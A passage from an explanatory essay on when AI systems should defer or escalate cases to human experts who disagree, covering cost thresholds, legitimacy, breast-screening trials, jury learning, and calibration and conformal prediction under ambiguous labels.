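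Yadav uses the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability *p*, and acknowledges that this is a modelling choice. A fraction of 0.5 may reflect disagreement over values rather than uncertainty about a fact.

Suppose all five clinicians put the chance of serious harm at 5%, but three of them consider that enough to call the message urgent. The vote share is 0.6, so a system that treats it as a probability marks the message urgent. A system that uses the clinicians' estimate of 0.05 leaves it in the queue, because 5 × 0.05 is less than 0.95. Neither system would send the message for review, even though their decisions differ.

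These clinicians disagree about the cost ratio itself. A clinician who acts at a 2% chance of harm implicitly treats a missed emergency as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who waits for 10% treats it as nine times as bad. Anyone who enters costs of 5 for a missed emergency and 1 for a false alarm has already accepted more risk than either clinician would. The calculation can't settle a dispute about the costs because they are its inputs. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that a contested or mistaken set of costs can direct review away from the people who need it.

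The calculation also depends on the review being correct. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, allow for a reviewer who is right with probability *a*, and whose mistakes are equally likely whatever the true answer. With the costs above, a review then has an expected cost of

0.5 + (1 − *a*) × (5*p* + 1 − *p*)

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, review is worthwhile only when *p* is between 0.13 and 0.29, and the largest saving falls from 0.33 to 0.17. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time or less, review is never worthwhile.

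Yu and colleagues studied warnings of river water too warm for salmon, where a thermometer shows who was right. When experts split three to two on a message, there is no such measurement to check the reviewer against. In a profession that splits 60 to 40, a reviewer who reads the same words will match a randomly chosen colleague only 52% of the time. Judged by agreement with colleagues, review looks like a waste of money, even if phoning the patient would lead to a better decision.

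Yadav treats a review as a decision by someone with the authority to make it, whether or not it uncovers an objective truth. A review might therefore be worth having even when it saves nothing.

### When review is worth having without a saving

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) treats legitimacy as the question of why those in control of an automated system are entitled to make its decisions. It argues that theorists often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with values such as fairness and accuracy. If legitimacy is a separate requirement, review may be necessary even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate or cheaper. But someone who wants to review disputed cases in particular still has to explain why legitimacy requires review in those cases.

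One argument for human decisions applies to undisputed cases as much as to disputed ones. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that in some high-stakes cases a judge or doctor owes people a human decision, made by someone who appreciates what is at stake for them. Susienka thinks this holds even if human experts would agree that an AI's decision was correct. On this view, the duty depends on the stakes and the relationship, so a patient about whom all five clinicians agree has as strong a claim to a human decision as one about whom they disagree.

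A more specific reason to review disputed cases is to make decisions more consistent. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for volunteer moderators on Reddit. It predicts which cases would divide the team and recommends that several moderators vote on them, so that a user's treatment depends less on who is on duty. In a simulation on a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases to a panel gave almost as much consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller set, labelled under a real community's rule, a similar result required sending 60% of cases.

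Yet voting helps least with the most evenly disputed cases. If 80% of moderators would remove a comment, two moderators judging it separately would disagree 32% of the time, and two separate panels of five would disagree 11% of the time. If only 60% would remove it, the figures are 48% and 43%. If moderators are evenly split, panels are no more consistent than single moderators. A classifier that gives the same answer every time is already consistent, so consistency is a better reason to prefer panels to single moderators than to prefer people to machines.

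When experts disagree about values, the best reason to review a case is legitimacy. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines the legal movement to guarantee people a human decision-maker. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq would rather have better machines than a legal right to a human decision, but concedes that algorithms may do worse than people at fundamental value choices. Deciding how much risk to accept on a patient's behalf is plausibly such a choice.

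Even then, the clinic may not need to review each message. Its managers could decide openly that a 5% chance of serious harm justifies a call at night, and the system could apply that threshold to everyone. This would answer the complaint about hidden averages, since named people would have made the choice and others could challenge it. The clinic would still need to review individual cases that the policy doesn't settle, such as when a patient in possible danger has asked it not to call because a violent partner answers the phone.

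How a case is reviewed also matters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which concerns public agencies, calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and also requires reasons, public participation and a way to have decisions reviewed. If a nurse records why a message can wait, the patient has something to contest. Clicking "not urgent" without giving a reason only replaces a hidden average with one person's hidden opinion. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) suggests, however, that platforms may struggle to find a process that all users accept for highly disputed content, although expert oversight and multiple perspectives can help.

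Reviews done for legitimacy use the same staff as reviews that prevent harm. With Yadav's costs and a reliable reviewer, each review of a message with *p* = 0.5 saves nothing, and it may displace a review at 1/6 that would have saved 0.33. Escalation can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Jafari and colleagues warn that when an AI system cuts short a supportive conversation to refer someone elsewhere, users with little access to professional care may suffer most. A clinic that accepts these drawbacks could divide its reviewers' time, ranking most messages by decision risk and reserving a fixed share for messages that raise a question of values it hasn't settled in its policy.

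## Who should decide a disputed case?

A clinic that sets reviewers aside for disputed messages still has to choose them. Assigning one more expert adds only one more opinion. If each clinician in the profession would independently call the message urgent with probability 0.6, two clinicians drawn at random would disagree 48% of the time, and the patient's treatment would then depend on which of them was on duty.

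The extra opinion is also weak evidence of what most clinicians think. A vote for "urgent" is only 1.5 times as likely in a profession where 60% hold that view as in one where 40% do. With either split, the majority votes of two five-clinician panels would still differ 43% of the time, and each panel would need about 60 clinicians to bring that figure below 10%.

### Five ways to settle a case

The right receiver depends on why the experts disagree.

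| Who or what decides | Cause of disagreement it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second reader | A slip, if the second reader works independently | One more reading, and no ruling if the two disagree |
| A panel | Slips, and differences in strictness between individuals | Several people's time, and a delay |
| A senior adjudicator | A vague category, or missing information that takes time or authority to obtain | Scarce time, and one person's threshold for everyone |
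| A cautious default | Missing information that nobody can get in time | False alarms |
| The affected person, told of both views | Different tolerance of a risk that is mainly that person's own | Distress, and a burden on someone who may be unwell |

A senior psychiatrist's ruling ends a dispute because the clinic has given the psychiatrist the authority to decide. The ruling is more likely to be correct than the judgments in dispute only if the psychiatrist is more skilled or learns something new, such as by reading the patient's record. If the dispute came from a vague category, the psychiatrist can do more good by writing down what "urgent" means, so that similar messages don't need a ruling in the future.

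A cautious default, such as marking every split message urgent, needs no receiver. It makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as the cost rule in the previous section implies. It isn't cautious when the action itself can do harm. For example, a phone call can harm a patient who lives with a violent partner.

The patient is the best judge of some disputes. A nurse could explain that some clinicians would see the patient tonight and others think tomorrow is soon enough, then ask which the patient prefers. The patient may also supply a missing fact, such as whether anyone else is at home. Asking the patient works badly when illness has impaired their judgement. The same approach fails in content moderation, where the author of a threatening comment would be deciding how much risk the threatened person faces.

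### How breast screening does it

Breast screening has combined several of these receivers for years. Two readers read each mammogram, and if both see nothing suspicious, the woman returns to routine screening. If they disagree, one radiologist or a group decides whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. The second reader is not always independent. At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

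Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of disagreements at one unit in Northern Ireland. Of the 815 women discussed at consensus meetings, 312 were recalled and 40 had cancer. About one in 20 disputed cases was therefore cancer, several times the usual rate in screening, so these disagreements were worth a second look.

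The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way to save the second reader for the riskiest mammograms. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI-supported procedure had four steps:

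1. The AI gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads a mammogram that scores 1 to 9, and two radiologists read one that scores 10.
3. The radiologists see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they can also turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them.
4. A radiologist who finds a case difficult can refer it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

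The AI never cleared a woman by itself. It used her predicted risk of cancer, not predicted disagreement, to set the number of people who would read her mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which add interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

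| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI support thus found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Since that whole range is below the researchers' preset limit of 20% more, the trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

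The higher sensitivity comes mostly from 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the ducts, which reduces the concern about harmless findings. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI support.

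*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows where the second reader was useful. Among about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 2,875 mammograms that scored 10 included 208 of the 244 cancers found, while the 30,464 that scored 7 or less included six. AI support did not change the share of women whose cases went to a consensus meeting.

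Using AI as one of the two readers can greatly increase the number of cases that need arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with AI in the records of 45,602 British women, and had 22 human readers arbitrate the cases in pairs. Arbitrations rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at a centre that arbitrates every proposed recall. Overall accuracy was no worse than with two human readers.

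Arbitration by human readers also undid most of the AI's early detection of cancer. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screenings or at the next round. After arbitration, only about 8% were still flagged. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of them, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators therefore often had good reason to reject the AI's evidence, even though its warning was right. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer.

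### Whose judgement should count?

Follow-up can eventually show whether an arbitrator was right about a mammogram. There is no such check for whether a chatbot's reply is offensive, so choosing who receives such a case partly means choosing whose opinion will prevail.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this choice can matter. In the study, 104 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A platform that escalated these conversations to its own experts would therefore be much stricter than one that convened a panel of users. The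 gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose adversarial conversations and balanced safe and unsafe labels when sampling them.

Raters in some ethnic groups also agreed with each other more than those in others, though the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a chance-corrected statistic, while White raters were the most likely to give their group's most common answer.

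Jury learning lets an operator state openly whose judgements a system should follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built such a system for toxic comments:

1. A model learns from past ratings how each individual annotator tends to judge comments.
2. The operator fills twelve seats by characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and politics.
3. The system draws annotators who fit the seats and predicts how each would rate a new comment.
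4. It repeats the draw 100 times and combines the results, so that the verdict does not depend on one lucky or unlucky jury.

The operator can see which jurors would probably dissent, and the system can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Sixteen moderators from Reddit and Discord designed juries for an imaginary platform. The annotators in the original data were 74% White, and the moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed more about the comments whose decisions were reversed than about the others (46.4% of annotator pairs disagreed, compared with 37.2%).

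Some of those reversals probably happened because the model was better, not because the juries were new. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted the average rating more accurately than the ordinary classifier even when the mix of annotators stayed the same. They also acknowledge that an operator could fill a jury with racists, and they propose publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can challenge it.

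Assigning seats by demographic group relies on a group's members judging alike, and recent evidence for this is limited. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity rate AI-generated images. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. These differences are statistically significant but predict an individual's opinion poorly. Young Black raters agreed with each other more than with people outside their group, so narrower groups can be more cohesive.

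Two later studies used the DICES ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity contributed more to polarised ratings than any other recorded characteristic did. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) trained models to learn the rules behind each group's majority vote, but warned against using them to predict what an individual values. Research cited in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that moral values and personal rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, but data on them costs more to collect.

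For the clinic, jury seats based on clinical outlook would make more sense, since Jafari and colleagues attribute their psychiatrists' disagreement to clinical frameworks and not to demographics. But the clinic would need several clinicians with each outlook to train the model. A simulated jury also suits disputes over values better than disputes caused by missing information, because its jurors can't phone the patient to find out more.

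### How receivers behave

The people who receive disputed cases have limited time. Warren and colleagues put Britain's shortage of clinical radiologists at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028. In their study, using AI as the second reader would halve the number of ordinary readings but add 1,834 arbitrations, which they assume take five times as long each. Their counts imply that total reading time would still fall by about a third, although they report 40%. Difficult cases would make up more of the remaining work. A routing algorithm can cap each person's share of cases, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

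Experts who receive a case may also defer to the AI that sent it. Lång and colleagues deliberately used this influence in MASAI by showing radiologists the risk scores, in the hope that low scores would discourage false alarms and high scores would prevent oversights. They also warned that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much.

The radiologists in the trial were told to recall any woman whose mammogram was in the AI's highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the earlier analysis, which covered roughly the first 15 months, the AI flagged 490 such mammograms, but the radiologists recalled only 189 of the women, of whom 136 had cancer.

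Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested the AI's influence more directly. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after seeing a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source (19.1% versus 13.6%).

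The difference came mainly from the AI's false alarms, some of which were easy to recognise, so it need not mean that radiologists distrust AI. The radiologists rejected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the radiologists did not catch enough of its extra false alarms. They also dismissed 13 of its correct warnings.

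The clinic could reduce the AI's influence by asking the nurse to record a judgement before seeing its answer. It should also state who is answerable for the result. Lång and colleagues favour leaving the final decision to radiologists, partly because the law on AI acting alone is uncertain. But doctors may fear a lawsuit more if they wrongly overrule an AI than if they wrongly agree with it, and that fear could lead them to approve its answers without properly reviewing them.

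### Too much escalation or too little?

Escalating too few cases harms people whose danger nobody examines closely, but escalating too many also harms people who were never in danger. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary, invasive procedures among the harms of false alarms in screening.

Robinson and Johnston report that the unit recalled 312 of the women whose readers disagreed, of whom 40 had cancer and 272 did not. Clearing every woman whose readers disagreed would have missed those 40 cancers, while recalling them all would have called back another 503 women. The abstract does not give the number of those 503 who later developed cancer, which is needed to judge whether the meetings were strict enough.

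Warren and colleagues' longer follow-up shows that arbitration in the AI arm spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but overruled a recall for about 117 women who had cancer or later developed it. Arbitration therefore avoided roughly 33 false alarms for each cancer passed over. Recalling those 117 women might not have found all their cancers, since some tumours may have been too small to confirm. A screening service could reasonably accept this trade-off, although it spares some women a false alarm at the risk of missing cancer in others.

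Managers can also see one of the two harms more easily than the other. Too much escalation immediately shows up in queues and overtime. A cancer that an arbitrator misses may not appear for three years, and a clinic may never learn what happened to a patient whose message it left in the queue. In content moderation, the author of a wrongly removed comment can complain to the platform, while someone upset by a comment that stayed up may leave without complaining.

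Escalating too many messages can cause the harm escalation is meant to prevent. Suppose the clinic's senior psychiatrist can review 12 messages in a shift and the system escalates 30, three of them real emergencies. If the psychiatrist reviews messages in random order, each emergency has a 60% chance of still being in the queue when the shift ends. If the system escalates only 12 messages, including the same three, the psychiatrist reviews all three emergencies during the shift.

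## What does calibration mean when experts disagree?

The rules for abstaining, deferring and escalating all compare a probability with a threshold, so they depend on accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. When experts disagree about a message, it isn't obvious which event to count.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A developer sorts the test cases into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

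ECE = sum over bins of (cases in the bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 20 messages.

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.125. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the last, and both gaps count against it.

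### When the more accurate model scores worse

An answer normally counts as right if it matches the majority label. Suppose clinicians split 60 to 40 on every message in a test set, and a model reports 0.6 for the majority label each time. Its top answer is always right, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 0.4. A second model that reports 1.0 for the majority label each time has an ECE of 0, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the disagreement. A system that hands over messages when confidence is below 0.9 would hand over all of these messages if it used the first model and none if it used the second.

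Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these sentence pairs. A predictor that reported the exact vote shares had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model trained on single labels, had an ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number before the softmax, reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03.

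The ECE here is calculated correctly, but it tests the model against the majority vote on file, whereas 0.6 is the chance of matching one clinician drawn at random. Developers can therefore keep the formula and change the labels it uses. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) draw a label for each test case at random from its vote shares, calculate the ECE, and average the result over 100 draws.

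They found that adjusting a model to fit majority labels can make it worse by this standard. In an artificial example, annotators agreed on two clusters of points and split 70 to 30 on a third. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it against randomly drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Fitting the temperature to the vote shares instead works better. On CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 51 people, one classifier's ECE against drawn labels was 4.29% with a temperature fitted to majority labels and 1.51% with one fitted to vote shares. On ChaosNLI, a larger version of RoBERTa had ECEs of 10.55% and 3.22%.

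In all eight of Tao and colleagues' comparisons, a single label per case, drawn at random from the annotators, worked about as well as the full vote shares. A clinic could therefore calibrate its system with one clinician's label per message instead of a panel's, provided that it picks the clinician at random each time. Four of the comparisons are weaker evidence for medicine because they used skin images with simulated annotators, whose mistakes depended only on the diagnosis and not on the difficulty of the image.

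### Comparing votes case by case

Even with a better target, errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose clinicians unanimously call half of the messages urgent and split evenly on the other half. A model that assigns "urgent" a probability of 0.75 every time matches a randomly chosen clinician 75% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its probability is off by 0.25 for every message, and it can't help anyone choose which ones to defer.

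Baan and colleagues compare the model with the voters on each case separately. Let *p* be the model's probabilities and *v* the vote shares. Their three measures are:

- The distribution error, DistCE = ½ × the sum of |p_k − v_k| over the categories.
- The entropy error, EntCE = H(p) − H(v), where the entropy H(p) = −(the sum of p_k log₂ p_k) is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread.
- The ranking score, which is the share of cases on which the model and the voters put the categories in the same order.

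If a model assigns the clinic's message a probability of 0.9 for "urgent" and the panel's share is 0.6, the distribution error is 0.3. The entropies are 0.47 and 0.97 bits, so the entropy error is −0.50, which means the model is more certain than the panel. A model that reported 0.4 for "urgent" would have an entropy error of zero, because a 40–60 split has the same entropy as a 60–40 split, but the ranking score would show that it had reversed the order of the labels.

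| On ChaosNLI | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but only about 15% of the distribution error, even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data, which gave it an advantage. Scaling reduced the number of predictions that were badly wrong, but also the number that were almost exactly right. With or without scaling, RoBERTa did much worse than a predictor built from 20 of each item's 100 votes.

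### What later measures add

Researchers have since adopted several other distances between predictions and votes. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines two of them. The Manhattan distance is twice the distribution error, and the soft Brier score is the sum of the squared differences. Distribution errors of 0.1 and 0.3 on two messages have the same average as two errors of 0.2, but a worse soft Brier score (0.10 against 0.08).

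For ordered categories, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report of a competition to predict annotators' disagreements, favours the Wasserstein distance. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes this as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose the categories are "today", "this week" and "never", and all five clinicians say that a patient needs a call today. Two models each put half their probability on "today", but the first puts the other half on "this week" and the second puts it on "never". The Manhattan distance is 1 for both models, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 steps for the first and 1 step for the second.

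A deferral system also needs to identify which cases people dispute, and a model can move closer to the votes on average without learning to do this. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a language model on ChaosNLI in three ways: with majority labels, with smoothed labels, and with the full vote shares. Smoothing takes 30% of the weight from each majority label and spreads it evenly over all three categories. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is least certain on the items that divided people most.

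| Training labels | ECE against the majority | ECE against vote shares | Soft Brier score | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.46 |
| Vote shares | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.64 |

The model trained on majority labels looks best on the usual expected calibration error (ECE) but is the worst on the next two measures. Label smoothing improved results on those two measures but not the entropy correlation, because it treats every item as equally ambiguous.

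### How far can a small panel be trusted?

These comparisons all treat the vote shares as exact, which is reasonable with 100 voters but not with five. If a profession is evenly split on a message, the share of a five-member panel that calls it urgent has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or about 0.22, and about one in sixteen such panels will be unanimous. The table gives the results for an evenly split profession and a model that correctly reports 0.5.

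| Panel size | Standard deviation of the share | Average distribution error of the correct model | Average entropy of the votes (true value: 1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

With five voters, even a perfect model has a distribution error of 0.19 on these messages, close to the 0.22 that RoBERTa scored against 100 voters.

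Errors in the vote shares average out over many messages, but errors in the entropy do not, because a panel that leans by chance towards either "urgent" or "not urgent" looks more united than the profession is. For small panels, Inoshita approximates this bias as (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where *n* is the number of annotators and *K* the effective number of labels. With three annotators and five labels, the bias is almost 1 bit, and the maximum entropy is only 2.3 bits. A model that correctly predicts a dispute will then look too uncertain.

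The earlier formula's estimate of the chance that two clinicians disagree has a similar bias when it is calculated from a panel's vote shares, but this bias can be corrected exactly. For a panel of n clinicians, the estimate is too low, averaging (n − 1)/n of the true chance. For a panel of five, multiplying the estimate by 5/4 removes the bias.

Small panels can also change which model scores better. Baan and colleagues call the distribution error a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. That holds only if the vote shares are exact. Suppose 90% of a profession would call a message urgent, and a panel of five votes on it. A model that predicts 0.9 has an average distribution error of 0.118, while one that predicts 1.0 has a lower error of 0.100. The soft Brier score correctly ranks the first model ahead, at 0.036 against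 0.056. It does so for any panel size, which makes it the better choice for a clinic with few labels per message.

Estimating how much experts disagree about a single message takes far more votes per message than estimating an average across many. In Kohli's data, the entropy of three people's votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, rising to 0.74 for ten people and 0.85 for twenty. A model trained on three votes per item got 81% of the available improvement in matching the vote shares, but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation, which leveled off at between 20 and 50 votes. With five labels per message, the clinic can pool hundreds of messages to check whether a reported 0.6 is right on average, but not whether it was right for one patient.

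Even unlimited votes would not show whether the clinicians are right. When a correct answer exists, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) also tests the votes themselves by checking whether answers with, say, 60% of the votes are correct 60% of the time. The votes on the veiled emergencies in the earlier example fail this test badly. All 20 emergencies were real, but a model perfectly calibrated to the vote shares would report 0.4 for each.

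### Sets of labels instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one, doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Suppose a developer wants the set to contain the correct label at least 80% of the time and has nine messages with known labels.

1. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct label of each message, and sort the results: 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95.
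2. Multiply the permitted failure rate, α = 0.2, by one more than the number of messages. The answer is 2, so the second-lowest value, 0.30, becomes the threshold.
3. For a new message, put every category with a probability of at least 0.30 in the set.

If the model gives a new message 0.85 for "urgent", the set contains only "urgent". If it gives 0.6, the set contains both categories. If a new message comes from the same source as the nine, its correct label is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the label falls below the threshold at most 20% of the time.

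It also assumes that the nine labels are correct. If they are majority votes, the sets have an 80% chance of containing the majority's label, and may leave out what many experts think. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, developed a Monte Carlo version, so called because it draws labels at random:

1. Turn the experts' opinions on each calibration case into shares that add up to 1.
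2. Draw several labels for each case, with the shares as probabilities. Ten draws for the clinic's message would give about six "urgent" and four "not urgent".
3. Record the model's probability for every drawn label and pool the results from all the cases.
4. Set the threshold near the fraction α from the bottom of the pooled list, with a small correction for the repeated draws.
5. For a new case, include every label at or above the threshold.

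A model that gives the clinic's message 0.9 for "urgent" thus adds about four values of 0.1 to the list. These low values reduce the threshold, which makes the sets larger.

They tested it on photographs of skin conditions, which Stutz and colleagues also used to study how to measure accuracy when labels are uncertain. The data cover 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist had ranked the plausible conditions for a case. A first choice counted 1, a second ½ and a third ⅓, and the researchers rescaled the totals to get the shares.

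The usual method had a coverage target of 73% (72% in the paper's summary), where coverage is the chance that a set contains a label drawn from the experts' shares. When it was calibrated with majority labels, the sets fell short by about 10 percentage points on average, and on one split of the data they covered 62%. The Monte Carlo version reached the target on average, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The larger sets could matter to patients, because the usual method sometimes left out melanoma when dermatologists had included it.

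The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. The stated coverage of 1 − α holds with one draw per case, but with ten draws the repeated copies of a case break an assumption of the proof, so Stutz and colleagues can guarantee only 1 − 2α, or 46% for a target of 73%. They restore nearly the full guarantee by setting aside some of the calibration cases for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) restores all of it with a different statistic.

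### When should a set trigger deferral?

A prediction set with more than one category is a natural signal to defer, but whether disputed messages produce such a set depends on the coverage target. Suppose the earlier example had 1,000 messages, 800 with unanimous panels and 200 with panels split three to two, and the model reported the exact vote shares. Drawing one panel label at random for each message would give about 80 minority labels to which the model assigned a probability of 0.4, about 120 majority labels at 0.6, and 800 unanimous labels at 1.0.

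| Coverage target | Place in the sorted list | Threshold | Split messages deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100th lowest | 0.6 | None |
| 95% | 50th lowest | 0.4 | All 200 |

With a 90% target, the system can leave out every minority label and still meet the target, because the majority label alone covers 92% of the drawn labels. The disputes would have an effect only if the clinic set a target above 92%. If the clinic calibrated the same model on majority labels, the lowest value in the list would be 0.6, and the system would defer none of these messages at either target.

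When a set contains several categories, the training-free method from *No Need for Learning to Defer?* scores each expert only on the test cases where both the correct label and the expert's answer are in the set. A dermatologist who often mixes up harmless lesions could still be the best person to tell melanoma from a mole.

On images of skin lesions, a training-free method combined a model that was 81.2% accurate with simulated experts who were at most 80.6% accurate. Together they reached 89.6%, with 39% of the images going to an expert. The best trained deferral rule reached 89.2% and deferred only 15%, partly because its classifier had trained for longer. The training-free method used 840 labels per expert instead of 8,000, so it took less work to set up, but it took more work to run because it deferred more images.

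The conformal guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not specifically to those the system decides itself. Suppose the sets contain the right category for 95 of 100 messages, and 50 of the sets have a single category. All five failures could be among those 50, which would give the system a 10% error rate on the cases it decides. The guarantee also doesn't cover the expert's decision on a deferred case. If the clinic tests its experts against panel votes, the method will favour whoever agrees most with the panel. The method sets α based on the accuracy it gives on past cases, so nobody at the clinic has chosen the coverage as a safety level.

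Coverage can also be uneven. A system with 80% coverage overall might cover 90% of routine messages but only 40% of the remaining fifth, which are harder. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that coverage may fail for inputs with similar features or for classes that are harder to recognise. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category, which *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) recommends when some categories are especially consequential. The clinic could protect urgent messages this way if it had enough of them to calibrate on. To do the same for disputed messages, it would have to rely on a model to predict which messages are disputed.

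A set that contains both "urgent" and "not urgent" doesn't show whether the message is disputed or unfamiliar to the model. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) replaces the set of labels with a region of possible label distributions. In principle, a narrow region around a 60–40 split would point to a dispute, while a region stretching from 10% to 90% "urgent" would point to an unfamiliar message.

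## How can deferral be evaluated without a gold standard?

A clinic that installs a deferral system needs to know how good the system's own answers are and whether passing messages to a person improves on them. Developers usually measure both by counting how often answers match a panel's majority vote. On disputed messages, this count can make a weak system look about as good as an expert.

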